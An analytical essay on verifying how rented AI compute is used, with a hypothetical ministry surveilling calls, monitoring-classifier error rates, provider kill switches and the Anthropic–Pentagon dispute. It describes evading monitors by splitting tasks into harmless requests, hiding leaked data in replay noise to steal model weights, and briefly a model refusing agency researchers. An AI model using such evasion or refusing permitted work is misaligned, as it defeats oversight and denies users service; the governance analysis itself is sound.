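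Storage would be cheap for the ministry too. At 16 kilobits a second, enough for compressed speech, 144 million hours of audio take up about one petabyte. But the ministry would have to keep all of it for as long as it wanted to be able to prove compliance. The check would therefore increase the risk of a leak for callers who might have expected the ministry to delete their recordings.

The operator could still leak some information unnoticed. The replay has to tolerate a little numerical noise, so the operator can hide roughly 0.1 bits in each token of output. The paper calculates that 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the ministry's 1,000 chips could leak 0.2 megabits a second, and stealing that model would take more than a year. But an hour of speech is only about 50 kilobytes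 of text, so the same leak could carry the transcripts of 1,800 hours of calls every hour.

The gateway is probably the most useful of these checks for a rule about how computing power is used, because it ties the ministry to the recordings it sent in. If the ministry labelled intercepted calls as helpline calls, a random challenge might force it to produce one of those recordings, and a harmless substitute would have a different hash. Someone would still have to recognise that the call had been intercepted.

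Devices between the servers could reveal more about the work itself, but Baker and colleagues calculate that the traffic passing one device would fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds. The devices would therefore have to record random samples, and if confidential computing encrypted the traffic, the ministry would have to share its keys.

### Machines that nobody declared

All of these checks apply only to machines that the auditor knows about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a provider's records cover only its own services, not computers that a customer runs itself. The ministry could therefore still transcribe the intercepted calls on its own computers or through another provider.

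Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips through the supply chain, which they expect to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Tracking should be easier because relatively few companies make the chips. Baker and colleagues would check only a random sample of chips, and would consider exempting people who own only a few.

In the ministry's case, that exemption would be a serious gap. Twenty chips running for a month supply 14,400 chip-hours, as much as the unverified 2 per cent, and they fit in three servers. Speech recognition can also run more slowly on ordinary processors, which a scheme for tracking AI chips would not cover. An invoice for three extra servers, or an employee who wonders what they are for, seems more likely to expose the ministry than a global register of chips.

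### A place to re-run secret jobs

Re-running jobs and challenging hashes both require somewhere to replay the ministry's work. The ministry won't want to send confidential recordings to the auditor's computers, and the auditor can't trust results from computers the ministry controls.

Baker and colleagues propose solving this with a small *trusted cluster* that the two sides secure in different ways. The auditor supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the result. The ministry controls the room and its connections and searches people as they leave, so it can ensure that only the agreed information gets out, which might be just a pass or fail for each job. The room may also need a metal enclosure to block radio signals.

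An exact replay may require the same type of chip that the ministry used, even if the auditor suspects that it has a hidden flaw. Software could imitate the chip instead, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing power. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order" and want work on it to start early.

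The ministry's version could be small. Thirty thousand ten-minute calls contain 5,000 hours of audio, which take 25 chip-hours to transcribe at 200 times real-time speed. A single eight-chip server would finish in just over three hours. The ministry and the auditor would find it harder to agree on who guards the room and who may enter it. They would also have to decide beforehand what happens when a job fails, since the natural next step is for a person to listen to the call.

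## Why proof of software is not proof of purpose

Everything the machines sign can be identical for a permitted job and a prohibited one, so a person may have to listen to the recordings to tell the jobs apart. Suppose a ministry has two folders of recordings, one from a helpline and one from an interception agency. The approved program transcribes the helpline calls, which is permitted, and then the intercepted calls, which is prohibited. The auditor receives the same measurement for both jobs because the machine measured the program before the program opened either folder.

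A log of hashes would at least identify the files, but it wouldn't show who recorded them or under what authority. Better hardware wouldn't help much, because the two jobs differ in how the ministry obtained the recordings and what it wants the transcripts for, and the computer holds no reliable record of either.

### Operations and reasons

In *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets*, Mittal and Thakkar (2026) examine whether a cryptographic key can work for only one purpose, such as paying a particular invoice. They accept from the start that a mechanism "sees operations, not reasons". A $50 payment to a merchant may settle an invoice or pay a bribe, and software that checks the amount, the merchant and the date would find no difference.

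They therefore distinguish two sets of operations for each purpose P. The mechanism enforces the *admissible set*, A(P). Whoever issues the key also declares an *intended use*, I(P), which lists what they meant to allow. The two sets can differ in two ways:

false permits = operations in A(P) but not in I(P)

false denials = operations in I(P) but not in A(P)

Suppose the ministry's program accepts any file in the helpline's archive. It would wrongly accept an intercepted call that someone copied into the archive (a false permit) and wrongly reject a genuine helpline call that someone saved elsewhere (a false denial). Cryptography can sometimes make it practically impossible to do anything outside A(P), but someone still has to judge whether A(P) matches I(P), and whether I(P) reflects the rule's purpose. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in international agreements, where inspectors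 who could verify a model's score on a risk test beyond doubt would still need a separate analysis to decide whether the rule deals with the danger.

An auditor can still learn something about purpose from behaviour. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, give the example of a hospital physician who sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that he owns. He may have wanted a diagnosis, which US health privacy law allows, or he may have wanted the fee. The auditor lists the actions open to him, their likely results and how far each one helps with the diagnosis. A physician who cared only about the diagnosis would choose the plan with the highest expected value of

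r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rᵢ is the contribution of step i to the diagnosis, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The method also excludes plans with redundant steps. If the X-ray already showed the problem clearly, sending it to the private practice would be redundant, so the auditor can conclude that it wasn't sent for the diagnosis. If sending it did help, the auditor learns only that diagnosis is a possible reason, since it may still have been sent for the fee.

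Behaviour can disprove a claimed purpose but can't confirm one. A helpline has no sensible use for a recording of two cousins planning a wedding, so finding one among the ministry's computing jobs would be good evidence of a violation. A recording of a caller asking about housing benefit fits the helpline's purpose, but it also fits a plan to find callers who criticise the government.

Contract writers have a reason to prefer terms that name the permitted use over terms that name a forbidden one. If a contract says "only for the helpline", an auditor can prove a violation by showing that a job couldn't have served the helpline. Proving a violation of "not for mass surveillance" requires showing that the job did serve surveillance, which is much harder to establish from behaviour alone.

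### Sorting rules by the evidence they need

Purpose is the hardest thing to check, but many usage rules concern things that are easier to check. For example, a rule about which model the ministry runs is almost entirely about operations.

| What the rule concerns | Example for the ministry | Main evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | Only helpline staff may use the service | Account logins and identity checks | Good for naming an account, weaker for naming the person or unit using it |
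| Where the machine is | Recordings must stay in the country | The provider's region records, with inspections | Fair, because a region setting doesn't measure a chip's location |
| Which model version runs | Only the approved speech-recognition model | Attestation that covers the model's hash | Strong if the hardware is genuine and nobody has tampered with it |
| How much computing the customer uses | No more than 720,000 chip-hours | Billing records, power meters and compute accounting | Strong for the total, poor for finding small jobs |
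| Which function the program performs | Transcribing speech but not identifying speakers | Attested source code that an auditor has read, tool permissions and output filters | Fairly strong within the program, but doesn't cover later uses of the transcripts |
| Whose data the program processes | Helpline callers only | Signatures from the recording equipment | Depends on who controls the signing key |
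| For what purpose and under what authority | Running the helpline, or carrying out a warrant | Signed warrants, human review and courts | Weak as technical evidence, because software can check a document but not the reasons behind it |

Most of this evidence is available now. Ansari rates account identification, region controls, usage metering, tool permissions and output filters as deployable, which means only that a commercial version exists. Ansari also considers twelve kinds of opponent, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the organisation that deploys it, its users and anyone who modifies it. Output filters are adequate against two of the twelve, partly effective against five and inadequate against five. Account identification is adequate against two, partly effective against two, inadequate against two and not applicable to the other six.

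Location records can be weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic, for instance, lets customers choose between US and global processing. According to Ansari, such records show where a service accepts and routes a request, but they don't establish which chip handled it.

Identity checks can cover purpose only by asking the customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals to make cloud providers check their customers much as banks do, including who owns the customer, who its key staff are and what it says it wants the computing for. The ministry would write "helpline transcription" on the form whichever folder it planned to use, though the form might later be evidence that an official lied.

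### Turning purpose into something a program can check

Rules can narrow the gap by specifying facts that software can test instead of a purpose. Mittal and Thakkar distinguish three kinds of guarantee. *Confinement* makes a prohibited operation computationally infeasible. *Mediation* relies on a trusted component to refuse the operation. Under *accountability*, someone can exceed a limit but leaves evidence that identifies them. Most checks on the ministry would be mediation, with the attested transcription program as the trusted component. Nobody seems to have published a field test of such checks on intercepted calls, so their design is the only basis for judging them.

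The program might accept only recordings signed by an approved source. The helpline's phone equipment would sign each call's audio, time and dialled number while recording, and the program would contain the matching public key. A file from the interception agency would have no valid signature. If the ministry added the agency's key to the program, the program's measurement would change.

This would be a real obstacle as long as the ministry couldn't use the phone equipment's private key. The ministry could still play intercepted calls to the helpline over the phone, but only in real time. Its unverified 2 per cent of chip-hours would be enough to transcribe 2.9 million hours of audio, and playing that much would keep about 4,000 phone lines busy all month. But with the private key, the ministry could probably sign all of those files within a day. The auditor therefore has to know who controls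 the key, and could compare the number of signed hours with the phone company's records of calls to the helpline.

An agency that may lawfully transcribe some intercepted calls needs a different check, such as a case or warrant number for each job. If the program accepts any number in the right format, an official can make one up, and the check will only record the false number. A better check would use an electronic warrant, signed by a court, that lists the phone lines and dates it covers. The program would compare these with the details attached to each recording.

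Mittal and Thakkar's payment token shows how such a warrant could work. The token authorises one payment, up to a cap, to one merchant within a set period, and its holder can pass on a narrower version but not a wider one. An agency with a two-month warrant could give a contractor a one-week version, which the contractor couldn't extend.

The signature would prove that the court approved these terms, but the program would still need a truthful label to identify which phone line a recording came from. An agency with a warrant for one line could attach that line's number to any other call. Tschantz and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier methods of enforcing purpose rules, which all assumed that someone had already labelled each action with its purpose. The court also depends on what the agency told it. An agency would probably insist on an override for emergencies, when there is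 no time to reach a judge. Accountability is more realistic than refusal in those cases, so the program might run the job, record who overrode the check and alert the auditor.

A cap on the number of people an agency may search for requires the program to keep a record of earlier searches. Mittal and Thakkar point out that a checker without a record can't tell a second use from the first, so a limit on use needs either a running count or a log that someone examines later. If each of the ministry's 125 servers kept its own count and stopped at 100 people, the ministry could search for 12,500. The servers would have to share a single counter that doesn't reset when they restart.

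Someone also has to decide what a limit should count. A search for the name of a protest mentions no individual but could return thousands of people, so a cap on results is safer than a cap on queries. Even then, a program can correctly enforce a limit of 100 people whether they are suspects or journalists.

Blocking certain tools is simpler than proving purpose. A transcription program with no code for recognising voices can't identify speakers, and an AI agent without a login for the interception archive can't search it. The block has to be in the software or its permissions, because a model might not follow a written instruction. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares a coding agent's built-in controls with the security rules people write for it. By a strict standard, only 4.4 per cent of the rules had a matching control.

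A more general difficulty is that the transcripts eventually leave the machine. The ministry could transcribe genuine helpline calls, pass every check, then copy the transcripts to an ordinary computer and search them for critics of the government. Mittal and Thakkar call this the *release problem*: once someone holds readable data, withdrawing a key doesn't end their access to it. The program could keep the transcripts inside the TEE and release only totals, such as the number of callers who asked about housing. That would protect callers better, but it wouldn't help a caseworker who needs to read what a caller said.

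### How often monitoring classifiers are wrong

A *monitoring classifier* is a program that reads requests to a model, or the model's outputs, and flags or blocks those that look prohibited. Developers can make running one a condition of a government contract, as OpenAI has done, and it might run inside a TEE so that nobody at the provider has to read the requests. It can detect violations that attestation misses because it examines what people send to the model. But it makes mistakes, and when violations are rare, most of its flags are false alarms.

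Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are prohibited. Its classifier detects 90 per cent of prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others:

true flags = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false flags = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

share of flags that are true = 90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9 per cent

More than 99 per cent of the flags are therefore false alarms. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, a day's flags take about 840 hours, or a full working day for 105 people. Detecting every prohibited request would add only ten true flags. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.001 per cent would help far more, because there would be only about 100 false alarms and nearly half of all flags would be true.

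Recent classifiers do better than the example in some respects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for its predecessor. At 10 million requests a day, that is 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. These rates include correct flags, but they should be close to the false-alarm rates if real attempts to get such help are rare.

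The system does this by screening every exchange with a check of the model's internal activity that needs very little computation, then passing only the suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds about 1 per cent to the computation required. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system, and none found a single method that drew out answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that the system resists attack, but it doesn't provide a detection rate for the calculation above.

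Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that a classifier the company built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration caught 94.8 per cent of nuclear weapons queries, with no false alarms, in a test on hundreds of artificial examples. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. If all the errors were missed queries, these figures imply that only about a quarter of the examples were harmless.

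If there were 100 harmless examples, a result of no false alarms would be consistent with a true rate as high as 3 per cent, or 300,000 false alarms in 10 million requests. The real rate is almost certainly far lower, since most people never ask about anything close to nuclear weapons, but a test of that size can't show how much lower. Anthropic has since deployed the classifier on Claude traffic, and its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that early data suggest it works well there.

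Published detection and false-alarm rates also depend on how evaluators count a filter's decisions. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a filter against malicious instructions hidden in the material that AI agents read. For the same test run, the filter's false-alarm rate is 11.70 or 1.51 per cent, and its detection rate is 94.77 or 0.80 per cent, depending on the counting convention. The filter also sent 68.5 per cent of the traffic to a human reviewer, which these rates don't show. A ministry and its auditor should therefore agree on what counts as a detection before they compare products.

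The number of flags can also far exceed the number of violations. In the example, there are 10,090 flags but only 100 prohibited requests. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* reports a milder case, in which an automated classifier found matching controls for 16.6 per cent of the written rules, almost four times the share that human reviewers supported.

All of these systems look for dangerous or malicious content, but even that may not reveal what someone intends. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that a developer may struggle to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb. The developer can still refuse to explain certain steps to anyone, but it can't refuse all requests to transcribe phone calls when the ministry rented the machines for that purpose.

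A classifier could look for calls that don't belong on a helpline. Genuine helpline calls usually include a member of staff, a greeting and a question about a public service, so a conversation between two cousins would stand out. But the classifier would also flag some wrong numbers and calls in which a family talks while on hold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the ministry's 850 million declared calls would produce 850,000 false flags. The ministry could also try to disguise intercepted calls by adding a recorded greeting to each one. The classifier would probably be most useful for helping an auditor choose which calls to check, since a sample weighted towards odd calls should find violations sooner than a random one.

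### Tasks split into harmless requests

The discussion so far has assumed that each prohibited request looks prohibited. In that case, counting flags by account can make up for a high rate of false alarms. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 1,000 each. An innocent account would receive one false flag a day on average. An account that sent all 100 prohibited requests would receive about 91 flags, so a reviewer could find it immediately.

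If 100 accounts sent one prohibited request each, each would receive about two flags on average. They would hardly stand out, because around 2,600 of the 10,000 accounts would receive two or more by chance. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across accounts, but a university's nuclear engineering department would probably trigger far more than average.

Surveillance may not involve any suspicious requests. One official asks a model to translate a conversation, another asks it to list the people mentioned, a third matches the names to addresses, and a fourth draws a diagram of who knows whom. These are all routine office tasks. Together they may produce a map of a protest movement, but no one could tell this from any single request, and the officials themselves may not know it.

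Cunningham and colleagues made their newer classifiers judge each answer together with the request, partly because people had got past the older ones by scattering a harmful request through a longer text. That helps within one exchange, but to detect the protest map, a monitor would have to keep requests for weeks and link them across accounts. This would create a sensitive record of what officials and citizens do. The monitor might still miss the last step if an official drew the diagram by hand or used another company's model. Even if it linked everything correctly, it would find a network of people but couldn't show whether the officials were investigating a protest or a tax fraud.

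### Why a classifier can't settle "lawful use"

Suppose the contract permits any lawful use, and a classifier receives the transcript of an intercepted call and a request to summarise it. Whether the request is lawful may depend on facts the transcript does not contain: whether a judge signed a warrant, whether it had expired, where the speakers were and whether the officials told the judge the truth. If the agency also supplied the warrant, software could check the signature and the dates, but not whether the application was truthful.

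Many legal questions also require judgement even when everyone agrees on the facts. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and restricts further uses incompatible with those purposes. Mittal and Thakkar think a mechanism can enforce a declared list of operations, but they say that whether a new use is compatible with the old one depends on context and is for the organisation in charge of the data to judge. They also cite Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's argument that nobody can trace purpose limits at the scale of machine learning.

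The ministry could easily face such a question if it wanted to search its helpline transcripts for signs of benefit fraud. The recordings would be genuine, the callers would be the right people and the software would be the approved version. One lawyer might say preventing fraud is part of running a benefits service, and another that people who called for help never agreed to an investigation.

Training the classifier on more examples wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because someone has to label each example as lawful or unlawful. If the ministry's lawyers did the labelling, the classifier would reproduce the ministry's view of its own powers. If the provider's lawyers did it, a company would be deciding what the state may do. A court could reject both views years later, after the classifier had approved millions of requests.

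## What providers can see and stop in shared, dedicated and disconnected data centres

Even a classifier that recognised every unlawful request would need somewhere to run and someone able to read its flags and act on them. Whether anyone except the ministry can do this depends mainly on who owns the building and who holds the administrator accounts.

### Four places to run the same job

In a shared commercial cloud, a ministry's virtual machines run in the same data centres as those of shops and universities. A government-only region, such as AWS GovCloud or Azure Government, is a separate set of data centres for public bodies and their contractors, and the provider screens the staff who run it. Amazon and Microsoft also operate dedicated regions for classified US data. These regions have no connection to the internet, and provider employees with security clearances run them. A government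 can also buy a disconnected system, such as the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, and run it on its own premises.

The table shows who usually controls what, though a contract can change most of it.

| | Shared commercial cloud | Government-only region | Dedicated classified region | Disconnected system run by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Provider | Provider | Provider or government, under government security rules | Customer |
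| Administrator accounts for the platform | Provider's staff | Provider's screened staff | Provider's cleared staff | Customer's staff |
| Platform logs | Provider | Provider, inside the region | Cleared staff, on the classified network | Customer |
| Updates | Provider installs them | Provider installs them | Cleared staff bring them in after checks | Customer decides whether to install them |
| Encryption keys | Provider by default, customer if it chooses | Same | Held inside the region, often by the customer | Customer |
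| Can the provider suspend service? | Yes, within minutes | Yes, unless the contract limits it | Only through cleared staff on the site | Not directly |

If the ministry's 1,000 chips were in a shared cloud, the provider's security team could notice a large upload from an interception agency's network and discuss it with the company's lawyers the same day. In a government-only region, fewer employees could see a record of the upload, but they could still discuss it with the lawyers. In a classified region, an employee who noticed the upload might commit a crime by describing it to a manager without the right clearance. With a disconnected system, the provider might know little more than how many servers it had delivered.

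The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sorts cloud services into *impact levels* according to the sensitivity of the data. A shared commercial cloud typically handles level 2, which covers public and other low-risk data. A government-only region typically handles levels 4 and 5, which cover controlled unclassified information, with the more sensitive information at level 5. A classified region typically handles level 6, which covers data classified up to secret. (The department merged levels 1 and 3 into the others years ago, and top-secret systems are outside the scale.) The levels set out how well a provider must protect the data, but an auditor has to read the contract to find out whether the provider may suspend the customer.

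The developer of an AI model may be able to see and stop less than the cloud provider can. If the ministry runs a licensed model in a cloud that the developer doesn't operate, the provider can see network traffic and close the account, while the developer may see nothing.

### Ways to stop a customer

The quickest way for a provider to stop a customer's work is to close or suspend the account. The provider can also disable a single service and leave the rest running, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025. In a classified region, the provider's cleared employees may have the same controls, but they work there with the government's permission, and the government could withdraw their access before they acted.

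A developer can refuse to release the key that decrypts its model, but the refusal takes effect only when a machine next requests the key. The key server must also be outside the customer's control, and a disconnected system can't reach such a server.

An expiring licence is therefore the main way for a vendor to keep some power over a disconnected system. The software stops after a set date unless the customer loads a new licence signed by the vendor. The customer could turn back its servers' clocks, so the software would need a hardware clock or counter that the customer can't reset.

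The length of the licence determines how much the ministry can do after someone discovers a violation. Its 1,000 chips, each working at 200 times real-time speed, can transcribe 4.8 million hours of calls a day. If the vendor discovers the violation halfway through a 30-day licence, the ministry can transcribe another 72 million hours before the licence expires. Halfway through a weekly licence, that falls to 16.8 million hours, but somebody has to bring in a new licence every week, and one missed delivery would also stop the helpline's transcription.

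An expired licence can block new workloads while letting existing ones run. Microsoft's Azure Local, which runs on a customer's own servers, normally has to contact Azure at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running but the customer can't create new ones.

Withdrawing updates is the weakest method, since a speech-recognition model that works today will still work next year. Without patches, the system would gradually become less secure, and the callers whose recordings it holds would be most at risk.

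### Anthropic's two restrictions

The best public evidence of what a supplier can see and stop inside a defence network comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, and the Pentagon. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these restrictions as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret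 facility clearance after an 18-month review, and Claude was approved for impact levels 4 and 5 in June 2025.

Anthropic then signed a two-year contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed similar contracts, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The article draws on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

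That autumn, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

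*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 9 January 2026 gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The memo also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, thinks this covers technical safeguards as well as contract terms. The agency that buys for civilian departments has drafted a similar clause, so civilian services such as helplines could end up under the same terms as military systems.

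A contract that allows "any lawful use" still limits the customer, because the Constitution and surveillance laws apply. But the customer is usually the first to interpret those laws, often with nobody else present. If the ministry's contract had this term, its own lawyers could approve the transcription of intercepted calls, and the provider would have to argue about statutes it isn't an expert in.

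Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. (The court later noted that the first threat implied the company was a danger and the second that it was essential to national security.) Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He formally designated it on 3 March.

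### Could a supplier stop the system in mid-operation?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, gave the written justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

A mistaken flag or a late licence could also stop a system that soldiers rely on. Even a minute's delay may be too long for a unit under fire that needs a translation, though a helpline can wait a day for its transcripts. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or condition critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. It also argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and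 the public.

But the memo was wrong about Claude. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model after deployment, and the government didn't rebut this. It can't read the Pentagon's prompts either. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. An update has to replace the whole model, and the cloud providers and the Pentagon have to test it first.

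The facts that answer Michael's objection also show that Anthropic couldn't enforce its own restrictions. The court describes the restrictions as a "purely contractual limit" on the Pentagon's use. According to The Intercept, Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether his company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Michael has said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. If so, they were asking for a say in operations but had no technical means of enforcing it, and real-time permission is the arrangement an army has most reason to reject.

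Suppliers have better options, though each gives up some control. One is to review use afterwards. The system runs every request and records it in a tamper-evident log, and a cleared inspector reads a sample of the log each week. This avoids interrupting an operation, but the inspector may learn of a violation only after it has done harm.

A supplier could also give notice before suspending service. Fourteen days' notice would let an army move to another model, but it would also let the ministry transcribe 67 million more hours of intercepted calls. The supplier could reduce this problem by blocking new projects immediately while letting existing ones continue, much as Azure Local does when its connection lapses. The contract could also list a few operations that nobody may interrupt, and exclude large searches of stored data from that list.

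These replies seem to work better for surveillance than for weapons. Mass surveillance accumulates over weeks, so a weekly review could catch it before most of the damage is done. An unlawful strike may be over in seconds, and a review afterwards can only help punish those responsible.

A customer can also protect itself by using several suppliers. Michael has called relying on one model a mistake, and said that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Anthropic to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Using several suppliers makes a sudden stop less dangerous, which weakens the argument against letting a supplier suspend service. But it also makes the threat of suspension less effective, because the customer can continue with a competitor that has fewer objections.

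### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for the company, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against it for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. It also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. The court accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

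On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the act covers risks from "any person", not only from adversaries. The majority concluded that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access to the model after delivery. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

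Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that by then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The appeals court relied instead on the company's control of training and its theoretical ability to send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court also cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during active operations could cost lives. The agency appears to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court had found that it was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had fixed the problem. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

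On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Case*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the California injunction blocks the broader ban, but the Pentagon may still exclude Claude from its own contracts.

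If the appeals ruling stands, US suppliers will have a reason to avoid enforceable limits. Anthropic lost even though it had no remote switch. If a developer added an expiring licence or a key it could withhold, the Pentagon would have a much stronger argument that the developer could disrupt an operation. The court didn't rule on such devices, and they might be acceptable if both sides had agreed to them in a signed contract. But a cautious company would probably decide it is safer to offer a military customer only restrictions it can't enforce.

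### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claims to have better protections than Anthropic had and quotes several clauses. The Intercept's records include an amended contract from the same day. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) examines another document from the same release.

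Less is known about the agreements that the Pentagon announced on 1 May with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The main accounts are Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) and Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), and both rely partly on people who wouldn't give their names. The evidence for each term therefore varies a lot:

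| Term or claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes | Contract text that OpenAI published |
| It may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons | Contract text that OpenAI published on 2 March |
| OpenAI's engineers may work inside military commands | Contract that the government released to The Intercept |
| A section on "System Oversight" exists | Same contract, but the government blacked out the whole section |
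| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement | OpenAI's description of what the Pentagon affirmed |
| The system runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI controls its safeguards | OpenAI's description |
| The Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI | Document that the government released, which both parties now call a draft |
| Google's AI is for "lawful operational use" on classified networks | Pentagon announcement |
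| Nvidia's terms refer to civil liberties and constitutional rights | Anonymous source, in the Los Angeles Times |
| One company's terms require human oversight of autonomous missions | Anonymous source, in Newsmax, which doesn't name the company |

OpenAI lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract is narrower. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The original surveillance clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities, which left room for constrained monitoring.

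After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause on 2 March that prohibits the deliberate tracking of Americans and covers personal data the government buys from companies, which the first text didn't mention. This closes an important gap, because an agency can buy location records without intercepting anything. Tillipman still sees two weaknesses. The clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so it may prohibit only what the government thinks those laws prohibit. The word "intentionally" could also exclude information about Americans that an agency finds while looking for something else. Under such a clause, the ministry could say that it was searching foreign calls and only incidentally collected information about the citizens on the other end.

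OpenAI also says its contract applies the surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so later changes to those laws can't loosen the contract's limits. The published clauses give a date for one weapons directive, but none of them applies today's version of the laws in general. Such a clause may be elsewhere in the agreement.

The "minimal refusal rates" document is harder to interpret. It is a version of a contract amendment called P00003, and Biddle found a separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to an amendment with that number. OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the final contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. The phrase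 is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted in February, but poor evidence of what OpenAI accepted.

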